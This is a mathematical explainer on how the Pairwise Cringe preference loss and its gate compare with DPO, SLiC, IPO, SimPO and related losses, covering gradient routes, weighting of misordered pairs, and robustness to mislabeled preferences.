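The pairwise loss is a product of two quantities that both depend on the model's weights, so its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{Pair} = g\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{Bin} + \mathcal{L}_{Bin}\,\nabla_\theta g$$

The derivative of a sigmoid is $g(1-g)$, and its argument here changes with the margin at a rate of $-1/\tau$. Substituting these gives

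$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{Pair} = g\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{Bin} \;-\; \frac{g(1-g)}{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}_{Bin}\,\nabla_\theta M$$

The term with $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ is the token route, which is the Binary Cringe update scaled by the gate. The term with $\nabla_\theta M$ is the margin route. Training moves against the gradient and $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ is always positive, so this term always widens the margin, which depends only on the two responses' total log-probabilities. Xu and colleagues point out both routes and describe the loss as combining elements of sequence-level methods, such as DPO and PPO, with token-level ones, such as Cringe and unlikelihood.

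The two routes are strongest on different pairs. The table gives each route's coefficient at several margins, with $b = -10$, $\tau = 10$ and $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ held at 120. In practice $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ would vary from pair to pair.

| Margin | Token route: $g$ | Margin route: $g(1-g)\mathcal{L}_{Bin}/\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| −40 | 0.953 | 0.54 |
| −10 | 0.500 | 3.00 |
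| 0 | 0.269 | 2.36 |
| +20 | 0.047 | 0.54 |
| +80 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The margin route's coefficient is largest at $M = b$, where $g(1-g)$ is one quarter and the coefficient is $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}/(4\tau)$. In this example that is 3.0, compared with 0.5 for the token route. The margin coefficient approaches zero when the model badly misorders a pair, because the gate is then so close to 1 that a small change in the margin barely changes it. For such a pair, Pairwise Cringe is almost identical to Binary Cringe, so the comparison between the two responses has practically no effect on the update.

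When the model already orders a pair well, both coefficients shrink, but the token route's shrinks faster. The ratio of the margin route's coefficient to the token route's is $(1-g)\,\mathcal{L}_{Bin}/\tau$, which rises towards 12 in the example as the margin grows. When $g$ is close to 0, the little training that remains on a pair therefore goes mostly towards widening its margin.

### How the margin route lowers the loss

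The margin is a difference, so there are two ways to widen it. Collecting the terms by response shows how much of the work falls on each. Writing $c$ for the margin route's coefficient,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{Pair} = -(g + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y_w \mid x) + c\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y_l \mid x) + g\,\alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{Cr}$$

At $M = b$ in the example, the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a coefficient of 3.5 and lowers that of the rejected response with a coefficient of 3.0. The Cringe term has a coefficient of only 0.005, so nearly all of the decrease for the rejected response comes from the gradient through the margin rather than from the token-by-token contrast that gives the loss its name. With averaged log-probabilities, the margin gradient is far weaker relative to cross-entropy on the preferred response, so the example overstates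 its effect in Xu and colleagues' own runs.

The contrast was meant to control which tokens replace the bad ones, and the margin approach has no such control. It pushes down the rejected response by reversing the cross-entropy loss, which unlikelihood and Cringe were designed to avoid.

Here, though, the gate limits that push. As the rejected response becomes less likely, the margin grows, and once it exceeds $b$, the coefficient falls by a factor of about $e$ for each additional $\tau$ of margin. But this limit applies to the response as a whole, so while the gate is open, the loss can keep lowering the probability of individual tokens that are already very unlikely.

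This shortcut can reduce the loss almost as much as making the preferred response more likely. Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −119 and the rejected one −109, giving a margin of −10 and a loss of $0.5 \times 120 = 60$. If training lowers the rejected response by 30 and leaves the preferred one alone, the margin rises to +20 and the loss falls to about 5.7. Raising the preferred response by 30 instead produces the same margin but also lowers $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ to about 90, so the loss falls to 4.3. Suppressing the rejected response therefore achieves over 95% of the same reduction without teaching the model what to write in its place. Cross-entropy inside the token route still pushes the preferred response up, but by then the gate has cut its weight to 0.047.

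The margin route has one advantage over binary feedback. When two responses begin with the same words, those words have the same context and the same gradient in both, so they cancel in $\nabla_\theta M$ and only the words after the responses diverge affect the update. The Cringe term instead penalises the shared opening in the rejected response while cross-entropy rewards it in the preferred one, as happens when a developer splits pairs into good and bad examples.

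The factor $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ sets Pairwise Cringe apart from most pairwise losses. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the usual form of these losses as a function of only the difference between two scores. Under Pairwise Cringe, two pairs with the same margin can have very different losses. If one pair has log-probabilities of −50 and −60 and another has −150 and −160, both have a margin of 10 and the same gate, but the margin route is about three times as strong on the second pair, perhaps only because its responses are longer.

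*WPO* (2024) proposes nearly the opposite weighting. Its method, weighted preference optimisation, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by weights that rise with the probability of both responses under the current model. The reasoning is that responses the model would produce are better evidence about its behaviour than responses it would almost never write. Pairwise Cringe instead gives more weight to the less likely pair. Xu and colleagues don't defend this extra weight, and it looks like a by-product of the multiplication in their loss.

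### The hard gate

Xu and colleagues also tried a gate that switches off abruptly:

$$g_{hard} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \le b \\ 0 & \text{if } M > b \end{cases}$$

With $b = -10$, a pair at a margin of −10.1 receives the full Binary Cringe update, and a pair at −9.9 receives none. The hard gate is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. The published code computes the gate with a yes-or-no comparison that passes no gradient, so the margin determines whether a pair trains the model, but no part of the update acts on the margin directly.

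A soft gate with a very small $\tau$ looks almost the same as a hard gate on a graph, but the two train differently. Lowering $\tau$ raises the peak of the margin gradient and narrows its range by the same factor. At $\tau = 1$, the peak in the example is 30 instead of 3, and the range of margins is a tenth as wide. The area under the curve stays equal to $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ however small $\tau$ becomes, but it is zero with the hard gate. A very small $\tau$ would give most pairs no margin gradient and a few pairs near the threshold a very large one, which is a good reason to avoid it.

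The soft gate won more comparisons in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and they speculate that the gradient it provides was the cause. Their comparison can't show whether they're right, because the soft gate differs from the hard one both in weighting pairs gradually and in adding the margin route. A fairer test would keep the smooth weights but stop the gradient from passing through them, as WPO already does. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) writes the WPO loss with each pair's weight inside a stop-gradient, which treats the weight as a constant when computing gradients, so the model can't lower its loss by shrinking the weight. Comparing Pairwise Cringe's ordinary soft gate with a stop-gradient version, which would have only the token route, would show what the margin route contributes.

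A later loss offers some indirect evidence. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, multiplied a sigmoid gate by a hinge, a term that grows in a straight line as the margin falls below a threshold $m_h$ and is zero above it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{dist} = \lambda \cdot \max(0,\; m_h - \Delta) \cdot \sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin in average log-probability, $m_s$ is the centre of the gate and $\kappa$ is its steepness, the inverse of a temperature. The product rule again gives two terms, but both widen the margin because the hinge is also a function of it. With SLIME's settings ($m_h = 1.5$, $m_s = 1$ and $\kappa = 2.5$), the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of about 1.19 times $\lambda$ at a margin of 0 and still 1.00 times $\lambda$ at −2. SLIME therefore keeps directly widening the margin of a badly misordered pair, whereas Pairwise Cringe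 changes that margin only as a side effect of training on tokens.

When Afanasyev and Iov removed the soft gate from SLIME while training Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, the model's score on MT-Bench fell from 6.15 to 5.80. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade answers out of ten. Removing the hard threshold instead lowered the score to 5.90. These differences come from one model and one random seed. They suggest that a soft gate can help, but SLIME also has separate terms for the preferred and rejected responses, so the result may not hold for other objectives.

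### Does the gate favour the right pairs?

Xu and colleagues justify the gate by saying that "model capacity is better spent on pairs that are closer in probabilities". This is plausible because each training step averages the gradients of many pairs, so a pair with a gate of 0.047 has little influence on the direction of the step. AdamW, the optimiser they used, also rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so when some pairs contribute little, the others can determine the direction of a step that is about as large as before.

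This rationale is only half right as a description of the loss, though. The margin route concentrates on pairs near a particular margin, which are the close pairs when $b$ is near zero, but the token route gives the most weight to the pairs that the model has most badly wrong. The rationale holds only if training gains little from pairs the model already orders well and badly misordered pairs deserve full weight. The evidence is better for the first of these claims.

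Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, examined which pairs preference training changes. They counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model gave the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, meaning a margin of zero or more. They trained three models with DPO, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

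Xu and colleagues' gate is meant to prevent this waste. Chen and colleagues found that the share of correctly ranked pairs and the win rate rose together early in training, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, the share kept rising while the win rate fell. They speculate that pushing margins too far damages the model's ability to write. If so, closing the gate also protects that ability.

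Chen and colleagues' explanation for the uncorrected pairs applies less directly to Pairwise Cringe. DPO measures how much the margin has grown since the reference model, so its loss can fall a long way before the order changes. They prove that the model correctly ranks a pair that starts at a margin of $-C$ only when the DPO loss on that pair is no greater than $-\log \sigma(\beta C)$. The loss on every pair starts at 0.693. With DPO's constant $\beta$ at 0.1, it has to fall to 0.313 for a pair whose margin starts at −10, and to 0.018 for one whose margin starts at −40. They list Pairwise Cringe among the losses that drop this dependence on a reference model. Its gate stays at least half open until the margin reaches $b$, wherever the pair started, so it might correct more pairs. However, they didn't train a model with it.

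They tested a version of DPO in which they could reduce the reference model's influence, even to zero. Ranking and win rate were more closely correlated when that influence was strong. A loss that works on the model's own margin may therefore correct the order of pairs better without producing better responses.

Some pairs are also misordered because of response length, not because the model misjudged them. Chen and colleagues found that four publicly available preference-tuned models ranked only 40% to 42% of AlpacaFarm's validation pairs correctly by summed log-probability. Dividing by length raised this to 53% or 54%. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their sums. A gate that uses sums would therefore start out wide open for many pairs simply because the preferred response was longer.

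*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also favours close pairs. It compares a trained model with its reference model to measure how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, ranks the pairs by this gap, and keeps only those below a threshold. This discards the easy pairs, whereas Pairwise Cringe only reduces their weight.

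### The case against badly misordered pairs

Several later methods put less weight on the pairs that Pairwise Cringe's token route weights most heavily. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the DPO loss by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability that DPO's implicit reward assigns to the observed preference. That reward is the same scaled log-ratio that BCO uses as its score. A low $p$ means training has so far favoured the wrong response, and the factor shrinks the loss on such a pair.

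With $\gamma = 0.05$, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct won 54.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, compared with 48.2% with DPO. The smaller Mistral-Base won 22.5%, compared with 20.6% with DPO. When Liu and colleagues instead gave more weight to misordered pairs, using a factor of $(1-p)^\gamma$, the model did worse than with DPO.

At first sight this counts against Pairwise Cringe's token route and in favour of its margin route, because Liu and colleagues describe FocalPO's gradient weight as a bell that peaks where the two rewards are nearly equal. Their formula gives a weaker contrast. Differentiating the loss with respect to the reward difference $z$ gives a weight of

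$$w(z) = p^\gamma\,(1-p)\,(1 + \gamma \log p), \qquad p = \sigma(z)$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, this weight peaks at a reward difference of about −2.2, where the pair is clearly misordered. A pair at −5 has a weight of 0.58, more than the 0.47 of a pair at zero. Compared with DPO, FocalPO reduces the weight by 12.5% at a difference of −1, 7% at zero and 3% at +1. A six-point gain in win rate is surprising for such a small change, and Liu and colleagues report these scores without error bars. Their reversed version also used an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05, so it differed from DPO much more. The experiment shows that strong emphasis on misordered pairs can hurt, but it provides little evidence about mild emphasis.

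Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested the idea of capacity more directly. They split a dataset in half, trained models with DPO on each half, and used the loss on the held-out half to measure how difficult each pair was. A difficult pair is one that a model trained on similar data still gets wrong. Across four models and two datasets, training only on the easier pairs gave better results than training on everything. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain didn't depend on their order.

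They then varied the size of the model. With Qwen-2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. These figures come from curves fitted to ten runs per size, with a reward model as the judge, so the percentages are approximate. The trend makes sense if difficult pairs are beyond what a small model can learn. Capacity does seem to limit preference training, as Xu and colleagues assumed, but that is a reason to leave out the hardest pairs, and their token route gives those pairs full weight.

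How a loss uses a hard pair may matter as much as how heavily it weights that pair. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings. DPO did worse on pairs with small gaps, but the same pairs helped when the model was trained only to imitate the preferred response. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO for pairs with clear gaps and supervised fine-tuning for the rest.

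Pairwise Cringe makes a similar switch, though it wasn't designed to. On a badly misordered pair, the margin route is gone, and with $\alpha$ at 0.01 the token route is almost entirely cross-entropy on the preferred response. This may make its weighting less harmful than the DPO results suggest. But the analogy is loose because Pang and colleagues measure closeness by ratings, not by the model's probabilities. The model can assign very different probabilities to two responses of nearly equal quality, or badly misorder a pair with an obvious winner.

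### When the label is wrong

Imitating the preferred response is safe only if the label is right. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks the advice to leave the battery out as the preferred answer. A model that has already learned to avoid this advice gives it a very low probability, so the margin is strongly negative and the gate is fully open. Cross-entropy then trains the model at full weight to reproduce the harmful advice.

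Statisticians call a method redescending if an observation's influence eventually falls to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that neither DPO nor the four variants they examined have this property for flipped labels. DPO's weight on a flipped pair approaches a constant as the model assigns the label less probability. *ROPO* (2024) similarly criticizes DPO for giving the most weight to pairs whose labels the model rates least probable, which may amplify errors. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply DPO's gradient by a power of the probability that the model assigns to the label, which removes the influence of a pair when that probability is close to zero.

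By that standard, only the margin route of Pairwise Cringe is robust. Its gradient shrinks toward zero on an extreme flipped pair, because $g(1-g)$ shrinks exponentially while $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ grows only in proportion to the margin. The gradient through the token route stays at full strength. KTO avoids this problem because its gradient shrinks on any response that the model has badly wrong.

Wrong labels are common enough for this to matter. Fujisawa and colleagues cite estimates that more than 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's dataset is inconsistent. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that human annotators agree only 59% to 68% of the time on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset scored by GPT-4. Removing pairs that a separate reward model ranked in the opposite order improved DPO results on almost all benchmarks for both a Llama and a Qwen model.

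Not every disputed pair is mislabeled, though. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of their pairs, which should have improved results if most of those labels were wrong, but results didn't improve. Researchers haven't agreed on a remedy. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one method that discards suspect comparisons but never reverses their labels, and another that gives every comparison some weight under the opposite label.

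Closing the gate on badly misordered pairs as well as on well-ordered ones would guard against flipped labels, but it would also suppress correctly labeled pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in a set of 2,000 pairs and tracked the weights from a loss that also uses a sigmoid to reduce the weight of some pairs. After one pass through the data, the average weight of the flipped pairs was only 16.9% lower than that of the others. Even among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, most of the labels were correct.

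## How do its margin and gate differ from those of DPO and other pairwise losses?

Most pairwise losses depend on a pair only through its margin $M$, so their gradients are $-\nabla_\theta M$ multiplied by a number. This number is the pair's weight, and it sets how strongly a training step widens the margin. Comparing weights shows which pairs each loss trains on and at what margin it stops widening them. DPO's weight is a constant times the Pairwise Cringe gate, with a separate threshold for each pair.

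### DPO and the reference margin

The RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, has an exact solution. The best model gives each response a probability proportional to $p_{ref}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The result is a loss on the language model itself:

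$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (M - M_{ref})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the same margin that Pairwise Cringe uses, and $M_{ref}$ is the reference model's margin on the same pair. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and $M_{ref}$ is a constant, so

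$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(M_{ref} - M)\big)\,\nabla_\theta M$$

The sigmoid in DPO's gradient is the Pairwise Cringe gate, $\sigma((b - M)/\tau)$, with $\tau = 1/\beta$ and $b = M_{ref}$. At the start of training, $M$ equals $M_{ref}$ for every pair, so the sigmoid is 0.5 whether or not the model orders the pair correctly.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the Pairwise Cringe gate has the matching temperature of 10 and a bias of −10. The table shows one pair that starts at a margin of −30 and another at +30.

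| Starting margin | Current margin | DPO's sigmoid | Pairwise Cringe gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −30 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| −30 | −10 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| −30 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.269 |
| +30 | +30 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| +30 | +50 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

DPO initially pushes as hard on the pair that the model already orders correctly as on the misordered one, while Pairwise Cringe barely pushes on the correctly ordered pair. DPO's push on the misordered pair also weakens early, with its sigmoid falling to a tenth of its starting value by the time the two responses are equally likely. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO left most misordered pairs misordered.

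Subtracting the reference margin corrects for length, which a gate on the raw margin doesn't do. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and Ying (2026) judge DPO by whether training has shifted the ratio of the two responses' probabilities toward the preferred response. They connect a low DPO loss to success on this measure, but they don't treat the measure as a complete account of response quality. A model can score perfectly on it and still give many rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred ones.

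Even with matching $b$ and $\tau$, Pairwise Cringe would differ from DPO because the sigmoid is the slope of DPO's loss, while in Pairwise Cringe it is a gate that multiplies the Binary Cringe loss. To get DPO's gradient from a gated loss, a developer would have to multiply the gate by $-M$, which is the cross-entropy on the preferred response plus the reversed cross-entropy on the rejected one, and stop the gradient from passing through the gate.

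### Losses that stop at a chosen margin

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes DPO, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and IPO (identity preference optimisation) as one family of losses, $f(\beta(M - M_{ref}))$, where $f$ is a convex function from classification. DPO uses a logistic loss, SLiC a hinge loss and IPO a squared loss. The weight on a pair is $-\beta f'$, so it depends on the slope of the curve at the pair's current position. All three curves slope downwards at zero, so training starts in the right direction. They behave differently once the pair is well ordered.

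SLiC's hinge falls in a straight line and then goes flat. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, give the version known as SLiC-HF:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SLiC} = \max(0,\; \gamma - M) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x, y_w)$$

With $\gamma = 10$, a pair at a margin of 9 has the same weight as a pair at −50, and a pair at 11 has none. The cross-entropy term still trains the model on the preferred response at any margin. Tang and colleagues omit that term and measure the margin from the reference model, as does *Cal-DPO* (2024). Their loss is $\max(0, 1 - \beta(M - M_{ref}))$, so the gradient is zero once the margin exceeds the reference model's by $1/\beta$.

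Xu and colleagues use "hard margin" for both the hinge and the hard gate they put on the Cringe loss, but the two losses behave differently. The hinge multiplies a hard gate by the remaining shortfall, $\gamma - M$. That shortfall reaches zero at the threshold, so the loss has no jump, and the only way to reduce it is to widen the margin. The hard-gated Cringe loss multiplies the gate by the Binary Cringe loss instead, so it could be 120 just below the threshold and then drop to zero. It trains only through the token route, so if the two responses share many phrases, cross-entropy on the preferred one may raise the probabilities of both and even narrow the margin. Xu and colleagues' finding that a soft gate outperforms a hard one is therefore not evidence that a logistic loss beats a hinge.

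IPO goes further than stopping and pulls the margin back if it overshoots:

$$\mathcal{L}_{IPO} = \left(M - M_{ref} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is a gain of 5. The weight is 10 at the start, zero at the target and −10 when the gain reaches 10, at which point training narrows the margin. Every pair has the same target gain, so a pair whose margin starts at −30 should finish at −25, still misordered, and one that starts at +30 should finish at +35. IPO controls how far the model moves from the reference model, and at this setting it corrects the order only of pairs whose margins start between −5 and 0.

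Published values of $\beta$ for IPO are hard to compare because papers write the loss differently. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts $\beta$ inside the square, as $(\beta(M - M_{ref}) - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. This keeps the same minimum but makes the gradient 100 times smaller when $\beta$ is 0.1. Tang and colleagues use a target of 1 instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which doubles the intended gain.

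SimPO (simple preference optimisation) keeps DPO's logistic curve but drops the reference model. It uses the difference between the two average log-probabilities, written $\bar{M}$ here, and a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimPO} = -\log \sigma(\beta \bar{M} - \gamma), \qquad \text{weight} = \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\frac{\gamma}{\beta} - \bar{M}\right)\right)$$

SimPO's gate is the Pairwise Cringe gate with $b = \gamma/\beta$ and $\tau = 1/\beta$, applied to the averaged log-probabilities that Xu and colleagues use in their published code. Each method also uses a single threshold for all pairs, so SimPO's gate is a closer match than DPO's. For Llama3-8B, Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma/\beta$ to 0.3. The sigmoid then falls to one half when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 35% higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

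| Loss | Formula | Weight on widening the margin | When the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta(M - M_{ref}))$ | $\beta\,\sigma(\beta(M_{ref} - M))$ | Never fully; it fades as $M$ rises above $M_{ref}$ |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0, \gamma - M) + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ | 1 below $\gamma$, 0 above, plus cross-entropy on $y_w$ | At $M = \gamma$, except for the cross-entropy |
| IPO | $(M - M_{ref} - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | $2(M_{ref} + \frac{1}{2\beta} - M)$ | At $M = M_{ref} + \frac{1}{2\beta}$; beyond that it reverses |
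| SimPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta\bar{M} - \gamma)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\bar{M})$, acting on $\bar{M}$ | Never fully; it fades as $\bar{M}$ rises above $\gamma/\beta$ |
| Pairwise Cringe | $g\,\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ | $g(1-g)\mathcal{L}_{Bin}/\tau$, plus token updates scaled by $g$ | Never fully; it fades as $M$ rises above $b$ |

For badly misordered pairs, the weights in DPO and SimPO approach their maximums, SLiC's weight is already at its maximum, and IPO's weight grows without limit. In Pairwise Cringe, the gradient through the margin vanishes and only the token updates remain.

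Suppose many judges compare the same two responses and 80% prefer the first. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average DPO loss is lowest when the margin has grown by 13.9, because the sigmoid of 1.39 is 0.8. The best increase is 3 for IPO and 10 for Tang and colleagues' version of the hinge. If the judges are unanimous, the best increase rises to 5 for IPO, stays at 10 for the hinge, and becomes infinite for DPO. The best increase therefore depends on the size of the majority for DPO and IPO, but not for the hinge. However, most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair appears unanimous.

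The same $\beta$ also restrains the model by different amounts in different losses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how Tang and colleagues approximate each loss near the start of training with a term that rewards a larger margin and a squared term that penalises leaving the reference model. Writing $z$ for $\beta(M - M_{ref})$, the logistic loss gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{8}z^2$, which is smallest at $z = 2$. Tang and colleagues' squared loss gives $-2z + z^2$, which is smallest at $z = 1$. The hinge has no squared term near zero, so nothing restrains the model until it reaches the threshold. When the researchers tuned $\beta$ separately for each loss, the losses gave similar trade-offs between performance and drift.

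### Which differences are only a change of notation?

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* treats two objectives as equivalent if they lead to the same ordering of responses. It builds each objective from three operations on a margin: adding a term, multiplying by a weight, and applying a function. An objective reduces to a standard form if the added term is a difference between two responses' scores, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the function is strictly increasing or decreasing. Of the 33 methods it examines, 25 meet these conditions, and they reduce to 14 distinct forms. Ten share DPO's form, including two derived from game theory, SPPO and Nash-MD. SPPO's margin contains the same four log-probabilities as DPO's.

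The paper doesn't classify Pairwise Cringe, but its test is easy to apply. Replacing $1/\tau$ with $\beta$ only renames a constant. Replacing a fixed $b$ with $M_{ref}$ is a real change because it adds a different amount to each response's score. Dividing by length is also a real change, and it puts SimPO in a different class from DPO. Pairwise Cringe as a whole fails the test because the factor $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ varies between pairs that share a prompt. KTO, BCO and WPO fail for the same reason, since their weights depend on the particular responses.

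Equivalence in this sense is a poor guide to how training will go. The DPO class includes cDPO, which has a finite best margin because it applies one soft target to every pair, while DPO has no finite best margin. The paper acknowledges that equivalent methods can have different gradients and reach different models. It also applies its third condition inconsistently, counting SLiC-HF and IPO as reducible even though SLiC-HF's hinge loss is flat beyond its threshold and IPO's squared loss rises again after its minimum. Its results are more useful for identifying methods that share a scoring rule than for predicting which methods will perform alike.

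### From support vector machines to the soft gate

Pairwise margins long predate language models. Xu and colleagues trace theirs to the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. In 1998, Ralf Herbrich and colleagues adapted the idea to ordered preferences. This kind of ranking machine scores each item and requires the preferred item's score to exceed the other's by at least a fixed amount, usually 1. SLiC's hinge loss, as Tang and colleagues write it, also uses a margin of 1. In a support vector machine, a penalty on the size of the weights stops the model from meeting the margin by inflating every score. DPO-style losses have no such penalty, and $\beta$ sets the scale instead.

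"Hard" and "soft" have changed meaning. In a textbook support vector machine, a hard margin allows no violations, while a soft margin allows them but penalizes them, usually with the hinge loss. Xu and colleagues call the hinge hard and reserve "soft" for smooth functions such as the sigmoid. As a precedent, they cite a classifier from 2000 with a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent, a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1.

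That precedent points to a property of the gate that the comparison with DPO hides. Treated as a loss in its own right, the gate is what classification researchers call the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = \sigma(-z)$. Its weight is bell-shaped, like that of Pairwise Cringe's margin gradient, and its values at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to 1. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that this constant sum protects a loss against wrong labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped and $R$ is the average loss with correct labels, the average loss with the noisy labels is

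$$(1 - \varepsilon)R + \varepsilon(1 - R) = (1 - 2\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon$$

With a quarter of the labels wrong, this equals $0.5R + 0.25$, so the model with the lower loss on the noisy labels also has the lower loss on the correct ones. DPO's logistic loss lacks this property. Its values at $z$ and $-z$ sum to 1.39 when $z$ is 0 and 3.10 when $z$ is 3, so flipped labels add a penalty that grows with the model's confidence. Nishimori and colleagues extend the proof to one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, but the proof still assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on the particular pair.

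The guarantee doesn't carry over to Pairwise Cringe, which multiplies the gate by $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$. Reversing the label changes $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$, because cross-entropy then applies to the other response, so the losses under the original and reversed labels no longer add up to a constant.

### Does a hinge train better than a logistic loss?

Wu and colleagues tested this by changing SimPO's curve while keeping its averaged margin. Their loss, RePO, is $\max(0, \gamma - \bar{M})$, where $\gamma$ now stands for SimPO's $\gamma/\beta$. Pairs with a margin below this threshold get a weight of 1, and those above it get 0.

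As $\beta$ grows, SimPO's sigmoid becomes steeper until it is indistinguishable from RePO's step. Wu and colleagues state that the gradients also become equal. This is true only after dividing SimPO's gradient by $\beta$, though the Adam optimiser largely removes such constant factors. When they raised $\beta$ from 1 to 10, SimPO's results improved with each increase and then levelled off. At $\beta = 10$ and a threshold of 0.3, the experiment compares RePO's step with a sigmoid that is already steep, falling from 0.953 at a margin of 0 to 0.047 at 0.6.

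As one would expect, the differences are small. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Model | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 24.1 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | 26.9 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama3-Instruct 8B, newer data | 33.9 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma2-Instruct 9B | 65.1 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.6 |

RePO leads SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Wu and colleagues report no error bars, so any one of these gaps could be chance, although RePO leads in all four comparisons. RePO beats SLiC-HF, the other hinge loss, by a much larger 6 to 24 points. Unlike SLiC-HF, RePO averages log-probabilities over length and has no cross-entropy term. How a loss measures the margin, or what other terms it adds, seems to matter more than whether it uses a hinge or a smooth curve.

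A hinge cuts off well-ordered pairs and gives all the others equal weight. A second experiment separates these two changes using RePO++, which gives pairs above the threshold zero weight but keeps the original sigmoid weighting below it. Wu and colleagues applied RePO and RePO++ to DPO and SimPO, on two models with three scores each. Both methods beat the original loss in all twelve comparisons. They describe RePO++ as better than RePO in most cases, but their figures show six wins for each. The benefit therefore seems to come from the cut-off, while grading the weights below it makes no consistent difference. Some of the gain over DPO may come from tuning the threshold, which ordinary DPO doesn't have.

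With a threshold of 0.4, the cut-off left 48% of pairs with no gradient at step 200 of a 467-step run and 58% at step 400, yet the model still reached its best performance. Raising the threshold kept more pairs in training and widened the average margin, but beyond a certain point the win rate fell. This supports Xu and colleagues' claim that pairs the model already orders well add little to training.

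Their choice of temperature looks less promising. If they used the averaging in their published code, their $\tau$ of 10 is a hundred times the 0.1 that corresponds to Wu and colleagues' $\beta$. With $b = -10$, the Pairwise Cringe gate would then hardly distinguish one pair from another, falling only from 0.289 to 0.250 as the average margin rose from −1 to +1. SimPO's sigmoid would fall from nearly 1 to 0.001 over the same range.

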